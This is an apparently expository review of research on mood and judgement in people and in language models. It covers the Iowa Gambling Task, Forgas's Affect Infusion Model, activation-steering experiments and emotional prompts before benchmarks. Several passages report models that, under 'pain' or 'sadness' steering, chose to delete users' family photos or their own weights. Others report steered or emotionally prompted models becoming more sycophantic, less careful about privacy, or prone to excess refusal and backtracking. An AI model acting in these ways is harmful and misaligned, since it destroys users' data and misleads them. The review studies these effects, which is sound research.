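Decks A and B look better at first but lose money in the end. The usual score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B. A player who takes 60 cards from C and D and 40 from A and B scores 20. Researchers also calculate the score for each successive block of cards to see how quickly the player learns.

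Marieke de Vries, Rob Holland and Cilia Witteman used the game to study mood in their 2008 paper *In the Winning Mood*. People in a positive mood began to favour the good decks earlier than people in a negative mood. This held both when the researchers measured people's existing mood and when they induced one. The difference appeared early in the game, when players seem to act on hunches about the decks. De Vries and colleagues concluded that a good mood makes people rely more on such hunches, which are usually right in this game.

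The game has better and worse choices, so here a mood affected a scored result. It did so early, when the players had seen too few cards to be sure which choices were better. After enough draws, the evidence heavily favours decks C and D, and a mood would have to be much stronger to change the choice. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because Ho and colleagues found that induced emotion had no significant average effect on how the models played the same game.

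### Forgas's Affect Infusion Model

Mood clearly influences some judgements but has little effect on others. Joseph Forgas proposed an explanation in *Mood and Judgment* (1995), which he called the Affect Infusion Model. "Affect infusion" means that a feeling becomes part of the material from which a person forms a judgement. In the model, the degree of infusion depends on which of four strategies the person uses.

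| Strategy | What the person does | When people tend to use it | Expected effect of mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Retrieves a judgement they have already formed | The subject is familiar and matters little to them | Small |
| Motivated processing | Looks for support for a conclusion they want to reach | They have a strong goal, such as protecting their self-esteem | Small |
| Heuristic processing | Takes a shortcut, such as asking themselves how they feel | The subject is simple and they have little time or interest | Large |
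| Substantive processing | Gathers information, interprets it and combines it | The subject is complex or unusual and they want to be accurate | Large |

Mood has little influence on someone's judgement of a film they have seen five times, because they can recall what they think of it. It also has fairly little influence on someone determined to defend a friend, because they look for evidence that serves that goal. Mood affects heuristic judgements when people take their present feeling as a reaction to the subject, as Schwarz and Clore proposed. It affects substantive judgements through memory and interpretation. A sad person who thinks hard about why a relationship failed, for example, will remember more unhappy episodes and interpret ambiguous ones more negatively.

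Forgas states his model in words, but a weighted average can illustrate it. Suppose a person's rating of a restaurant is wK + (1 − w)M, where K is the rating their knowledge supports, M is the rating their mood suggests, and w is the weight on knowledge. With K = 7 and M = 4, a regular customer with w = 0.95 rates the restaurant 6.85, and a newcomer with w = 0.6 rates it 5.8. The same mood lowers the newcomer's rating eight times as much. The margin account makes a similar prediction for language models.

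The model also predicts, contrary to common sense, that mood matters *more* when people think longer about a difficult subject, because they draw on more material that the mood can colour. Forgas tested this by asking happy and sad people to judge couples who were either well matched or oddly matched. People took longer to judge the odd couples, and mood affected those judgements more. In another set of studies, mood influenced people's explanations of serious conflicts with their partners more than their explanations of minor ones.

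Constantine Sedikides reported a related result in 1995 for people's views of themselves. Mood affected how people rated themselves on traits peripheral to their self-image, but not on traits they considered central. People tend to be more certain about their central traits, so this is close to comparing answers they already have with answers they must work out, using questions with the same subject and format.

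Critics can object that the model fits any result. If mood changes a judgement, one can always say afterwards that the person constructed it, and if mood has no effect, that the person retrieved it or was pursuing a goal. The explanation is informative only if evidence other than the mood effect shows which strategy people used. Forgas's measurements of thinking time help to identify the strategy, though people may be slow for other reasons.

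The experiment on people who had to justify their decisions also fits poorly with the prediction about careful thought. They paid more attention to how they reached their judgement, and their anger influenced it less. The effect of careful thought probably depends on what people are thinking about. Thinking longer about an odd couple brings up more memories that a mood can influence, but thinking about whether their own verdict is fair can show people that their mood is irrelevant, as the question about the weather did.

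The model can also account for the weak replications of the weather result. Most adults may have a settled view of their lives and retrieve it when an interviewer asks. If so, mood should make little difference. But unless researchers check separately whether people retrieve that view, this is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that critics complain about.

### Does mood leave knowledge alone?

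The best evidence that depression leaves knowledge largely intact comes from tests of old, well-practised knowledge. Vocabulary scores hold up fairly well in people with depression, and so does the ability to read aloud irregularly spelled words such as "depot". Clinicians therefore use word-reading tests to estimate how able a patient was before becoming ill. However, part of the similarity between patients and healthy people in published studies is artificial, because researchers often choose comparison groups with matching scores on these tests.

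Other abilities hold up less well. In 2013, Hannah Snyder combined 113 studies that compared people with major depression to healthy people on tests of executive function, the abilities used to plan, switch between tasks and suppress automatic responses. The patients did worse on all the main types of test, by between 0.32 and 0.97 standard deviations, which puts the average patient between about the 37th and 17th percentiles of the healthy group. These tests measure accuracy or speed, so depression is associated with lower scores as well as gloomier opinions. Snyder also found that patients were slower in general, but that slow movement alone could not account for the results.

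Rock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014 from 24 studies that all used the same computerised set of tests. Patients with depression scored between 0.34 and 0.65 standard deviations below healthy people on measures of executive function, memory and attention. People whose depression had lifted still scored between 0.52 and 0.61 standard deviations below healthy people on executive function and attention.

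If a low score persists after the mood has lifted, the mood at the time of testing can't be the whole cause. Depression also brings poor sleep, loss of motivation and often medication, and some people may have had weaker executive function before they became ill. The comparison with healthy people is therefore evidence against the claim that depression leaves abilities intact, but poor evidence of how temporary sadness would change a given person's score.

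In experiments on acute stress, researchers induce the state themselves and measure performance soon afterwards. In 2016, Grant Shields and colleagues combined the results of such experiments and found that stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and the ability to switch between tasks. The average effects were small, and those on self-control were mixed. Stress also changes hormone levels and heart rate, so it is more than a bad mood, but these results show that a temporary state can lower scores on tests with right answers.

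Mood can also affect how easily people recall what they know. Gordon Bower's 1981 paper *Mood and Memory* describes experiments in which he used hypnosis to make people happy or sad while they learned lists of words, and later tested them in the same mood or the opposite one. They remembered a list much better when their mood matched the one in which they had learned it. Bower proposed that emotions are linked to memories in a network, so that feeling sad partly activates whatever a person learned or experienced while sad.

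That effect proved unreliable. In 1985, Bower and John Mayer reported that they had failed to replicate it. Later work suggests that it depends on how people form and retrieve the memory. Eric Eich and Janet Metcalfe found in 1989 that it was stronger for words people had generated themselves than for words they had read. It is also easier to detect when people recall words unaided than when they recognise them, because a recognition test supplies the word itself as a cue and mood then matters less. A multiple-choice question similarly shows the answer among its options, so a person's score could stay the same even in a mood that made the fact harder to recall unaided.

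Mood thus seems to have little effect on long-established word knowledge, but more on unaided recall and demanding mental work. The evidence doesn't support the idea that mood affects only opinions and not knowledge.

### Typical and maximum performance

A distinction from psychological testing explains why a good test of ability can be a poor guide to everyday conduct, even when mood stays the same. In a textbook first published in 1949, Lee Cronbach separated tests of *maximum performance*, such as intelligence tests, from tests of *typical performance*, such as questionnaires about everyday habits. The first kind measures how well people do when they try their best, and the second measures what they usually do.

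Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction between maximum and typical speed to more than a thousand supermarket cashiers in 1988. They measured maximum speed by having cashiers ring up standard trolleys of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could, knowing they were being timed. They took typical speed from the stores' electronic records of ordinary shifts. The two speeds correlated at only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones, so maximum speed accounted for about 2% of the variation in typical speed in the first group and about 10% in the second.

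Both measures concerned the same skill in the same job, but under different conditions. According to Sackett and colleagues, people show their maximum performance when they know that someone is assessing them, accept the instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. On an ordinary shift, a cashier's speed also depends on how hard they choose to work. Supermarkets may be an extreme case. In 2012, Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman combined the available studies of various jobs and estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between typical and maximum performance after statistical corrections. This is moderate but leaves most of the differences in typical performance unexplained.

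These correlations show that ranking people by their best work can give a very different order from ranking them by their usual work. They compare different people, so they don't show that a passing state changes what one person does. A capability benchmark is closer to the timed trolley than to the ordinary shift, because the model is asked for the right answer and scored on it. PropensityBench, which offers a choice between a safe tool and a forbidden one, is closer to the ordinary shift. The analogy is limited, because a cashier can decide to slow down when nobody is watching, whereas a model's behaviour could differ between the two kinds of test without any such decision.

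### A difference of degree

Mood has least influence on answers that people already have and can retrieve, and more on those they have to put together from incomplete or ambiguous information. Researchers who study mood in animals rely on this idea when they test responses to ambiguous signals instead of familiar ones. Whether a question has a right answer seems to matter less, and is a poor predictor of how much mood affects the response. For example, a sad story raised people's estimates of the number of deaths from floods, which is a factual question, but in large samples a rainy day hardly changes how satisfied people are with their lives.

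This is a difference of degree, and the evidence for it is uneven. Sedikides's comparison of central and peripheral traits and Forgas's experiments with couples support it directly. So does the replicated finding about ambiguous events, although that finding concerns lasting differences between people, not induced moods. Several of the best-known effects come from small studies and were smaller or less consistent in replications. The studies also rarely gave the same people, in the same induced mood, both factual questions and free judgements that they were equally uncertain about, so the objection about ceiling effects in language models applies to people too.

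## Experiments that alter a model's internal activations

Comparing factual answers and free judgements in the same induced state is much easier with a language model than with people, because researchers can return the model to the same starting point as often as they like. With activation steering, they can keep the prompt the same and compare the model's output with and without an added direction associated with an emotion. Any systematic difference must come from the added direction, though not necessarily from the emotion it is named after.

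*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Sofroniew and colleagues identified representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations predicted the model's preferences and other behaviour, and altering them changed both. Researchers outside the company that built a model can usually do such experiments only if the model is open-weight, because they need access to its activations.

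### How to build an emotion direction

Berg and Kaiser first had another model write short first-person passages. It wrote 56 for each of four positive states, such as contentment and relief, and four negative ones, such as frustration and dread, plus 96 emotionally neutral passages. They ran each passage through the model under study, recorded its activations at the middle layer and averaged them over the passage's tokens.

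Subtracting the average for the negative passages from the average for the positive ones gives a raw valence direction, d. It may also contain differences that have nothing to do with emotion, such as subject or style. To reduce these, Berg and Kaiser found the ten directions along which the neutral passages varied most and removed them from d:

v = d − Σᵢ (uᵢ · d) uᵢ

Here u₁ to u₁₀ are the ten neutral directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and uᵢ · d measures how much of each one d contains. To steer the model, the researchers replace its activation h at a token with

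h + c · v / ‖v‖

where c is the length of the push. A positive c pushes the model towards the positive states and a negative c towards the negative ones.

The experimenter has to choose the steering strength, c. Berg and Kaiser capped it for each model at the highest value that kept the text coherent. They also steered with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. If a random vector changes behaviour as much as the valence vector does, the change can't be attributed to valence.

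### Steering a choice without changing the text

A steered model writes different words, which stay in its context. If it later makes a different choice, it may be responding to those words. Berg and Kaiser designed an experiment to separate this effect from any direct effect of the altered activations.

The researchers had models "visit" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and write a few sentences about every visit. They steered a model only during its visits to one of the zones, then turned the steering off and asked it which zone it would like to continue in. They measured its preference as the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name, at temperature 1. Positive steering made the model describe a zone more positively and made it more likely to choose that zone.

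In another version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then had it process this fixed text again, adding the valence direction only at the tokens belonging to one zone. Language models store some of their computations for earlier tokens and reuse them to produce the next one, so the steering changed these stored computations even though the text stayed the same. This shifted the model's choice in proportion to the strength of the steering, while random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

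The effect was robust in five of the seven main models but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B. It was nearly absent in a version of OLMo-2-32B that had completed only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. It emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Neither zone is more correct than the other, so this is good evidence that altered activations can shift a free choice. It doesn't settle whether the stored trace amounts to a lasting state, and we can't infer from the choice of zone alone whether factual accuracy would have stayed the same.

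### Directions for success and failure

Directions built from emotional passages may carry associations from human writing about emotion. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) avoided such passages in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained several language models to move through a maze whose contents had no emotional meaning, rewarding some moves and punishing others. They extracted one direction from the activations on rewarded paths and another from those on punished paths.

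The two directions were nearly opposite, and both affected models' behavior on tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering with the punishment direction made models describe their own condition more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and backtrack excessively. Steering with the reward direction had the reverse effects. The punishment direction also resembled directions for negative emotions and raised the probability of words about failure and impossibility.

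These effects appeared even in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the training used an existing representation of how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals. They call this "functional welfare" and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

Greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. Extra backtracking may correct a mistake, or it may make the model hit its length limit before it answers. So the changes in confidence and refusals don't show whether accuracy also changed.

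*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) examines confidence in more detail. It uses 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant tries to discover a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from replies of +1 and −1. After working out the rule, the assistant satisfies it at some point in its next paragraph. Jiang and colleagues subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activations before that point from those after it. The resulting "value" direction is meant to represent whether the current approach is likely to succeed.

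Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to say that a partly finished solution to a competition mathematics problem would turn out right. It also made Qwen less likely to say yes when asked whether the solution would turn out *wrong*, so the steering wasn't simply making the model say yes. High-value steering reduced backtracking, and low-value steering increased it. On 225 programming problems, high-value steering made the programs shorter, with fewer comments, while low-value steering made them longer, with rambling comments about the model's reasoning.

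An ordinary benchmark wouldn't record these changes, but a user would notice them. For example, someone checking a program might no longer have the comments that reveal what the model was unsure about. Accuracy could rise or fall, because a model that backtracks less keeps more of its correct first attempts but also more of its mistakes.

### A pain direction and harmful choices

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) measured both choices and factual accuracy under steering. They built a "pain" direction in 25 open-weight models by comparing sentences about five kinds of pain, from injury to humiliation and repeated failure, with control sentences. The controls covered fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts.

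The choice of controls strongly affects what such a direction represents. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity between the pain and negative emotion directions was 0.21 with this method, but 0.77 when the researchers compared both with neutral sentences instead. The pain direction is therefore mostly what remains after removing much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states.

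Tagliabue and colleagues ran their main experiments on behaviour with three Qwen 2.5 models. They first fine-tuned the models to stop them from answering that an AI doesn't feel pain, so the rates may not apply to the released versions. The models then chose between two buttons with written descriptions, such as one that deletes the photos of the user's children and another that deletes the user's spam. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The fear, sadness and random directions had the same length as the pain direction.

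| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos rather than do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos rather than turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos rather than their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights rather than turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
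| Give a low-effort answer rather than a thorough one | 3% | 10% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| Agree with a false claim rather than correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |
| Send a false answer rather than the accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The fear direction rarely had more effect than a random one, so pushing the activations equally far towards an unpleasant emotion isn't enough to produce the destructive choices. The sadness direction produced many of them when the alternative was to do nothing, but far fewer when the alternative was to turn on a lamp. The pain direction hardly affected honesty, and even its effect on effort was about the same as fear's. An evaluator who tested only for dishonesty or agreement with false claims would have missed the large changes in the other rows.

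The same steering barely affected factual accuracy. On 200 short factual questions from PopQA, the 32B model answered 138 correctly under the pain direction and 137 without steering. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about nine percentage points either way, though comparing the answers question by question would probably narrow it. The model also answered 130 easy two-option questions, with the options in both orders, and got 100% right without steering and 99.6% with it. These questions are the better comparison because, like the buttons, they require a choice between two options.

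A ceiling effect is an unlikely explanation for such a contrast, because the rate of harmful choices also started at an extreme. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos instead of the spam in 404 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate was probably below 0.75%, or log-odds of −4.9. Steering raised the rate to 94%, or log-odds of about 2.8, so the shift was probably at least 7.6. If the model favored the right answer to an easy question by log-odds of 6, an equal shift against that answer would make it wrong more than four times in five. The easy questions may have had larger margins than that, but the effect was probably selective.

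It is less clear whether steering changed the model's preferences. In another test, Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. The unsteered model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. The steered 32B model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering may therefore make the model more likely to choose any option that describes harm, whatever the question.

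This also weakens the evidence that the model's capability was intact. Deleting spam is obviously better than deleting family photos, yet the steered model often got this wrong. Ordinary factual questions can't reveal this fault because they have no harmful option. A better control would use questions with clear right answers, including some where the wrong options describe harm and others where the correct option does.

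Steering made the 72-billion-parameter model delete the photos instead of doing nothing in 51% of trials, compared with 11% when steered in a random direction. But its accuracy on the easy two-option questions also fell from 100% to 76.5%, about halfway to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its harmful choices may therefore reflect a general loss of ability to choose correctly between two options. The steering strength may also have been wrong, because the researchers set it using layer 60 but ran the experiment at layer 46.

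### Political answers and strategic games

Emotion steering can shift individual answers without changing an overall result calculated from them. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave steered models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches people with political parties by their views on policy statements. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and negative emotions moved them to the right. The party ranking remained stable in all 84 steered conditions.

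This is possible because a party's rank depends on total agreement over many statements. If the model agrees with one party on 25 statements and with the next on 20, a few changed answers won't reverse their order. Like a benchmark average, the ranking can hide changes in individual answers. Emotion may therefore have affected the model's political answers even if the ranking is stable, and changed answers alone don't mean that the model switched parties.

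An effect would have been hard to find in the other two models. Qwen 2.5 7B was locked into its answers on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%, so their margins may have been too large for the steering to overcome. Their essays or advice might have been less stable than their questionnaire answers.

Hollbeck and colleagues also built a direction for the contrast between moral rules and consequences. It changed Mistral's answers to moral dilemmas as expected but had no effect on its political answers. It failed even on the dilemmas in Gemma. So a direction can work on the task it was designed for without affecting one that seems closely related.

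Steering also changes choices in games about cooperation and competition. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) adapted seven classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, to situations from strategy games and everyday jobs. They built emotion directions from people's descriptions of emotional events. Steering with these directions shifted the models' decisions, but the effects were often unstable, and some models shifted the opposite way from what research on people would predict.

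A separate check by Lin and colleagues suggests caution about the names of such directions. They steered Qwen 2.5 models at one layer at a time and asked the models to pick their current emotion from a list. Steering towards anger made "anger" the leading answer at up to 29 of 88 layers, but steering towards fear made "fear" the leading answer at no more than seven, whatever the steering strength. Self-reports are an imperfect test, but a "fear" direction may fail to change a choice because it never induced anything like fear.

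### When accuracy changes too

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that emotional steering can affect reasoning. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B along valence (how positive or negative an emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much control it implies). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the features that changed most when they varied the emotional label on a fixed task, then shifted the model's activations along those features.

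Steering can alter performance on tests with verifiable answers, as well as free-form writing and agentic choices. The E-STEER method changed performance on logic, mathematics and programming tests. Moderate settings generally worked best and extreme ones worst. Valence had the largest effect. Across its settings, the difference between the best and worst performance was 71.2% of the average.

The random-feature control supports the decline at extreme settings more strongly than the gains at moderate ones. On the logic test, changing the valence features produced a range of scores equal to 34.1% of the average, while changing randomly chosen features produced a range of only 3.4%. The best valence setting improved success by an average of 3.4% over neutral, no more than the variation under random features. Because Sun and colleagues compared the best of several settings with neutral, noise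 alone would usually produce an apparent improvement, even if none of the settings helped.

Part of the decline may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Positive valence increased the share of readable answers within the length limit by 33.1% compared with negative valence. A model that is still reconsidering its solution at the limit gets no mark, even if it was about to give the right answer.

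Sun and colleagues also steered an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and carrying out steps. The module that carried out the steps changed least. They attribute this to its mostly using tools for well-defined operations, whereas planning and deciding leave more room for judgement. The agent's overall success still varied widely, with a range across the valence settings equal to 145.2% of the average. Agents have to get a sequence of decisions right, so a state that affects planning can lower the final score even if each tool call is correct.

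Mildly positive valence was best for simpler reasoning tasks, and mildly negative valence for the agent. Mildly negative valence also reduced the probability of unsafe output by 52.7% compared with neutral. In the experiments by Tagliabue and colleagues, however, the pain direction, which is also negative, increased destructive choices. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and methods differed, but they show that negative states don't always make models less safe.

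In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2026) introduced PsySET, a benchmark that measures how well steering works and its side effects on safety and truthfulness. They found that steering models toward joy could make them less careful about privacy and less robust to adversarial factuality tests, in which a prompt contains false information that the model should correct. Steering them toward anger made their output more toxic but made them better at resisting attempts to extract confidential information.

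A model may go along with false information in a prompt even when it has learned the correct fact, so joy could lower the score without removing any knowledge. Asking the same factual question directly would help show whether the model still has that knowledge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also studied prompting and fine-tuning, so this side effect may not be specific to altered activations.

### Random directions and excessive strength

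At a minimum, a steering experiment needs controls that use more than one random direction of equal length. Tagliabue and colleagues tested 100 random directions on the 32B model. On four comparisons that offered no relief from pain, such as photos against spam, the typical random direction led to a harmful choice in 5% to 21% of trials, while the pain direction did so in 76% to 94%. On each comparison, at most five of the 100 matched the pain direction.

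The result was much weaker for five buttons that promised to relieve the model's pain but also caused harm. The pain direction led to the harmful choice 44% of the time, compared with 22% for the median random direction. But 22 of the 100 random directions led to that choice at least as often as the pain direction did. A researcher who had tested only one or two random directions could easily have concluded that the effect was specific to pain.

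A direction taken from real text may have a stronger effect than a random one simply because it matches something the model uses, whether or not that is the named emotion. Directions for other emotions are therefore a stricter control than random ones. The contrast with fear supports the claim that the pain direction has a specific effect, but the partial overlap with sadness suggests that the effect isn't unique to pain.

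Strong steering can damage a model's writing long before the text becomes gibberish. In tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.0 out of 5 for fluency. One steering method, applied at every layer, conveyed the intended emotion in 73% of open-ended replies, with a fluency of 4.5. Stronger steering raised the success rate to 92% but lowered fluency to 2.4. With a few examples in the prompt instead of steering, the model reached 87% with a fluency of 4.6, so altering activations wasn't the most effective way to change its tone while keeping its writing fluent.

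Banayeeanzade and colleagues treated steering that broke the model's writing as a failure of the method and kept only methods that scored at least 4 for fluency. The filter is sensible, but fluent output doesn't guarantee sound judgement. The steered models in the button experiment usually replied with a valid button name, even when they called the same button both better and worse. Researchers therefore need to test accuracy and comprehension at the same steering strength they use to measure choices.

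Tagliabue and colleagues found only a narrow range of usable strengths. At half their main strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and the rate at which the model deleted its own weights instead of doing nothing rose only from 5% to 15%. At the main strength, it reached 75%. If the log-odds had shifted in proportion to the strength, as in the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the rate would have been about 37%. At one and a half times the main strength, the model's choices depended heavily on which button came first. The main results therefore come from a strength close to the one at which the model's behaviour breaks down.

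Ordinary conversations also probably don't push a model this far. Tagliabue and colleagues chose a layer at which the pain direction was about 60% as long as the activation it was added to. They also tested the 32B model without steering, on 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it. Such conversations activate the pain direction, but the model never chose the destructive button in 560 trials, so the 75% rate under steering is not an estimate of how often an insulted model would choose it. The model might still have made milder harmful choices, which this test didn't offer.

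Steering also can't show that a direction is *necessary* for a behaviour. To test necessity, researchers remove the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain directions from all 25 models and replayed the hostile conversations. In 24 models, the replies were essentially unchanged. The exception, Gemma 2 2B, treated the hostility as a joke in up to 26 of 100 replies, which it had never done before the removal. The models had shown little distress to begin with, so the removal could not change much. A stronger test would remove a direction from a model that already misbehaves after ordinary text, such as repeated rejection, and check whether the misbehaviour stops without the model losing accuracy.

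## Experiments that put emotional text or optimised inputs before a task

Chatbot users can't alter a model's activations, but they often write to it when angry, worried or delighted. Researchers imitate this by putting emotional text before a task, without changing the model. This method is closer to ordinary use than steering, and it works on models that aren't open-weight. But text carries information as well as emotion, so a model that answers an angry user differently may just be responding sensibly to what the user wrote.

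### Emotional sentences before benchmark questions

Zhao and colleagues took questions from six benchmarks covering school arithmetic (GSM8K), medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning problems. For each question, GPT-4o wrote opening sentences of five to eight words that expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise without changing the facts. One angry opening was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" The main experiments used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

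Accuracy hardly changed in most combinations of model, benchmark and emotion. The GSM8K results also include GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The ranges below cover all six emotions.

| Model | Accuracy with no emotion | With an emotional sentence in front | With the question itself reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 94.6–95.4% | 88.4–93.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9–94.9% | 87.0–92.2% |
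| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.6–95.1% | 87.2–93.3% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.7–94.2% | 86.7–92.7% |

For three of the four models, no emotional sentence changed accuracy by more than half a point. GPT-OSS did worse with five of the six emotions, and its largest loss was 1.8 points, with anger. On a test of about 1,300 problems, a loss of that size would be borderline statistically significant on its own, but it is weaker evidence as the largest of 24 comparisons. The five losses may point to a small real effect, but all six comparisons use the same baseline score, so a baseline that was unusually high by chance would produce the same pattern.

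The last column shows that the test could detect a harmful change. Rewording the question lowered accuracy for every model, by as much as 7.8 points. The rewording may have made some problems harder to understand, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of emotion. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference.

On the medical questions, Zhao and colleagues compared statements such as "I am angry" with "I am extremely angry" and found at most a mild downward trend in scores as the wording got stronger. They also had four graduate students write emotional sentences, and Qwen3-14B scored about as well with these as with sentences written by GPT-4o. That comparison used only 219 questions, so it could have missed a difference of a few points.

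Results varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and likely reactions. The same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context interacts with questions about what people think and feel. Another explanation, based on the margin account, is that the options in such questions are often close, so any disturbance would change more answers. Measuring the margins on each benchmark would help decide between the two.

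Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On five benchmarks, it matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions. They take this as evidence that different questions respond to different emotions, and that the near-zero averages hide real effects. But the comparison is lenient, because a program could beat the average by learning which emotion does the least harm on each benchmark and always choosing it. Comparing the program with the best single emotion for each benchmark would be a stricter test.

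All these sentences express the *user's* emotion, which the instructions to GPT-4o described as a feeling about the assistant's attempt to solve the problem. A model may detect a user's anger without any change in its own tendencies. Steady accuracy could therefore mean that the model entered a state that didn't affect its accuracy, or that it never entered one. To find out which, researchers would need to test whether the same sentence changes something else, such as the model's behaviour on an unrelated open-ended task. Zhao and colleagues used only short prefixes and measured only the accuracy of single replies, and they note that effects might be larger in longer conversations or free writing.

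### Accuracy and the tone of feedback

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, measured accuracy and the tone of open-ended replies in the same model, GPT-4o mini. They wrote 17 messages that expressed anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement, and the model wrote another 415. They attached these messages to factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. In one question, the user asks for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate and wrongly guesses nitrogen.

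They also attached the messages to requests for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini then compared its feedback with and without the emotional message and picked the more positive version. A result of 50% means the message made no difference. The last column of the table averages the results for the three types of work.

| Emotion | Who wrote the message | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | How often feedback with it was more positive |
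|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Model | 93.0% | 92.9% | 52% |
| Anger | People | 92.0% | 91.9% | 46% |
| Joy | Model | 90.0% | 90.8% | 60% |
| Joy | People | 91.0% | 92.6% | 55% |
| Insecurity | Model | 92.0% | 92.0% | 24% |
| Insecurity | People | 92.0% | 92.0% | 39% |
| Encouragement | Model | 89.0% | 89.5% | 65% |
| Encouragement | People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 47% |

Patel and colleagues report that every change in accuracy was below 2%, although the rise from 91% to 93% with human-written encouragement is a relative change of 2.2%. Even that rise is no larger than the noise, because accuracy without any emotional message varied from 89% to 93% between the rows, more than any message changed it.

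The tone of the feedback changed much more. With model-written messages, it became more positive after encouragement and much less positive after insecurity. The figures only partly support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that positive emotions make the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to please the user at the expense of accuracy. After human-written encouragement, feedback on mathematics and poems was slightly less positive than usual. The measure also doesn't account for whether the work deserved praise, so more positive feedback isn't necessarily sycophantic.

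Another weakness, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used GPT-4o mini to write the messages, answer them and judge the answers. The model may respond unusually strongly to its own style of writing. The researchers also ran no tests of statistical significance, and some messages contained more than emotion. In one mildly angry example, the user finds the situation annoying but says they can "probably manage" it on their own, which gives the model a reason to offer less help. The results suggest that emotional messages can change the tone of feedback while factual accuracy stays about the same, but they don't show that the model's opinion of the work changed.

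### From anxiety prompts to a gambling game

Other researchers have tried to give the emotion to the model instead of the user. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues induced anxiety in models and then gave them decision tasks. One task was the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Ho and colleagues report that anxiety increased both exploration and bias. More exploration isn't necessarily worse play, since it helps a player find the better machine early on and only wastes turns later. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than those of 2023.

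*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues, 2025) concerns the anxiety a person feels at a particular moment, rather than a lasting tendency to worry. As Ho and colleagues describe this line of work, models' answers to standard emotional questionnaires change with the state that researchers try to induce. These self-reports can't show whether the model would also decide differently, and a model may describe itself as anxious merely because that fits the preceding text.

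Ho and colleagues tested decisions directly, using the Iowa Gambling Task. In people, a good mood helped players favour the better decks sooner. The researchers first asked a model to imagine a scene that would produce happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. They then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own statement, so that the model would be less likely to reply that it has no emotions.

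To check the induction, Ho and colleagues had six models rate how pleasant and how intense the feeling in the scene was, 40 times for each emotion. The ratings mostly fell where psychologists place the same emotions for people, and those for anger were consistent and far from neutral. The researchers excluded Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-mini from the main experiment because their ratings for anger and sadness overlapped. This check shows that the models could write and recognise emotional scenes, but it is weaker evidence that the emotion persisted into the game.

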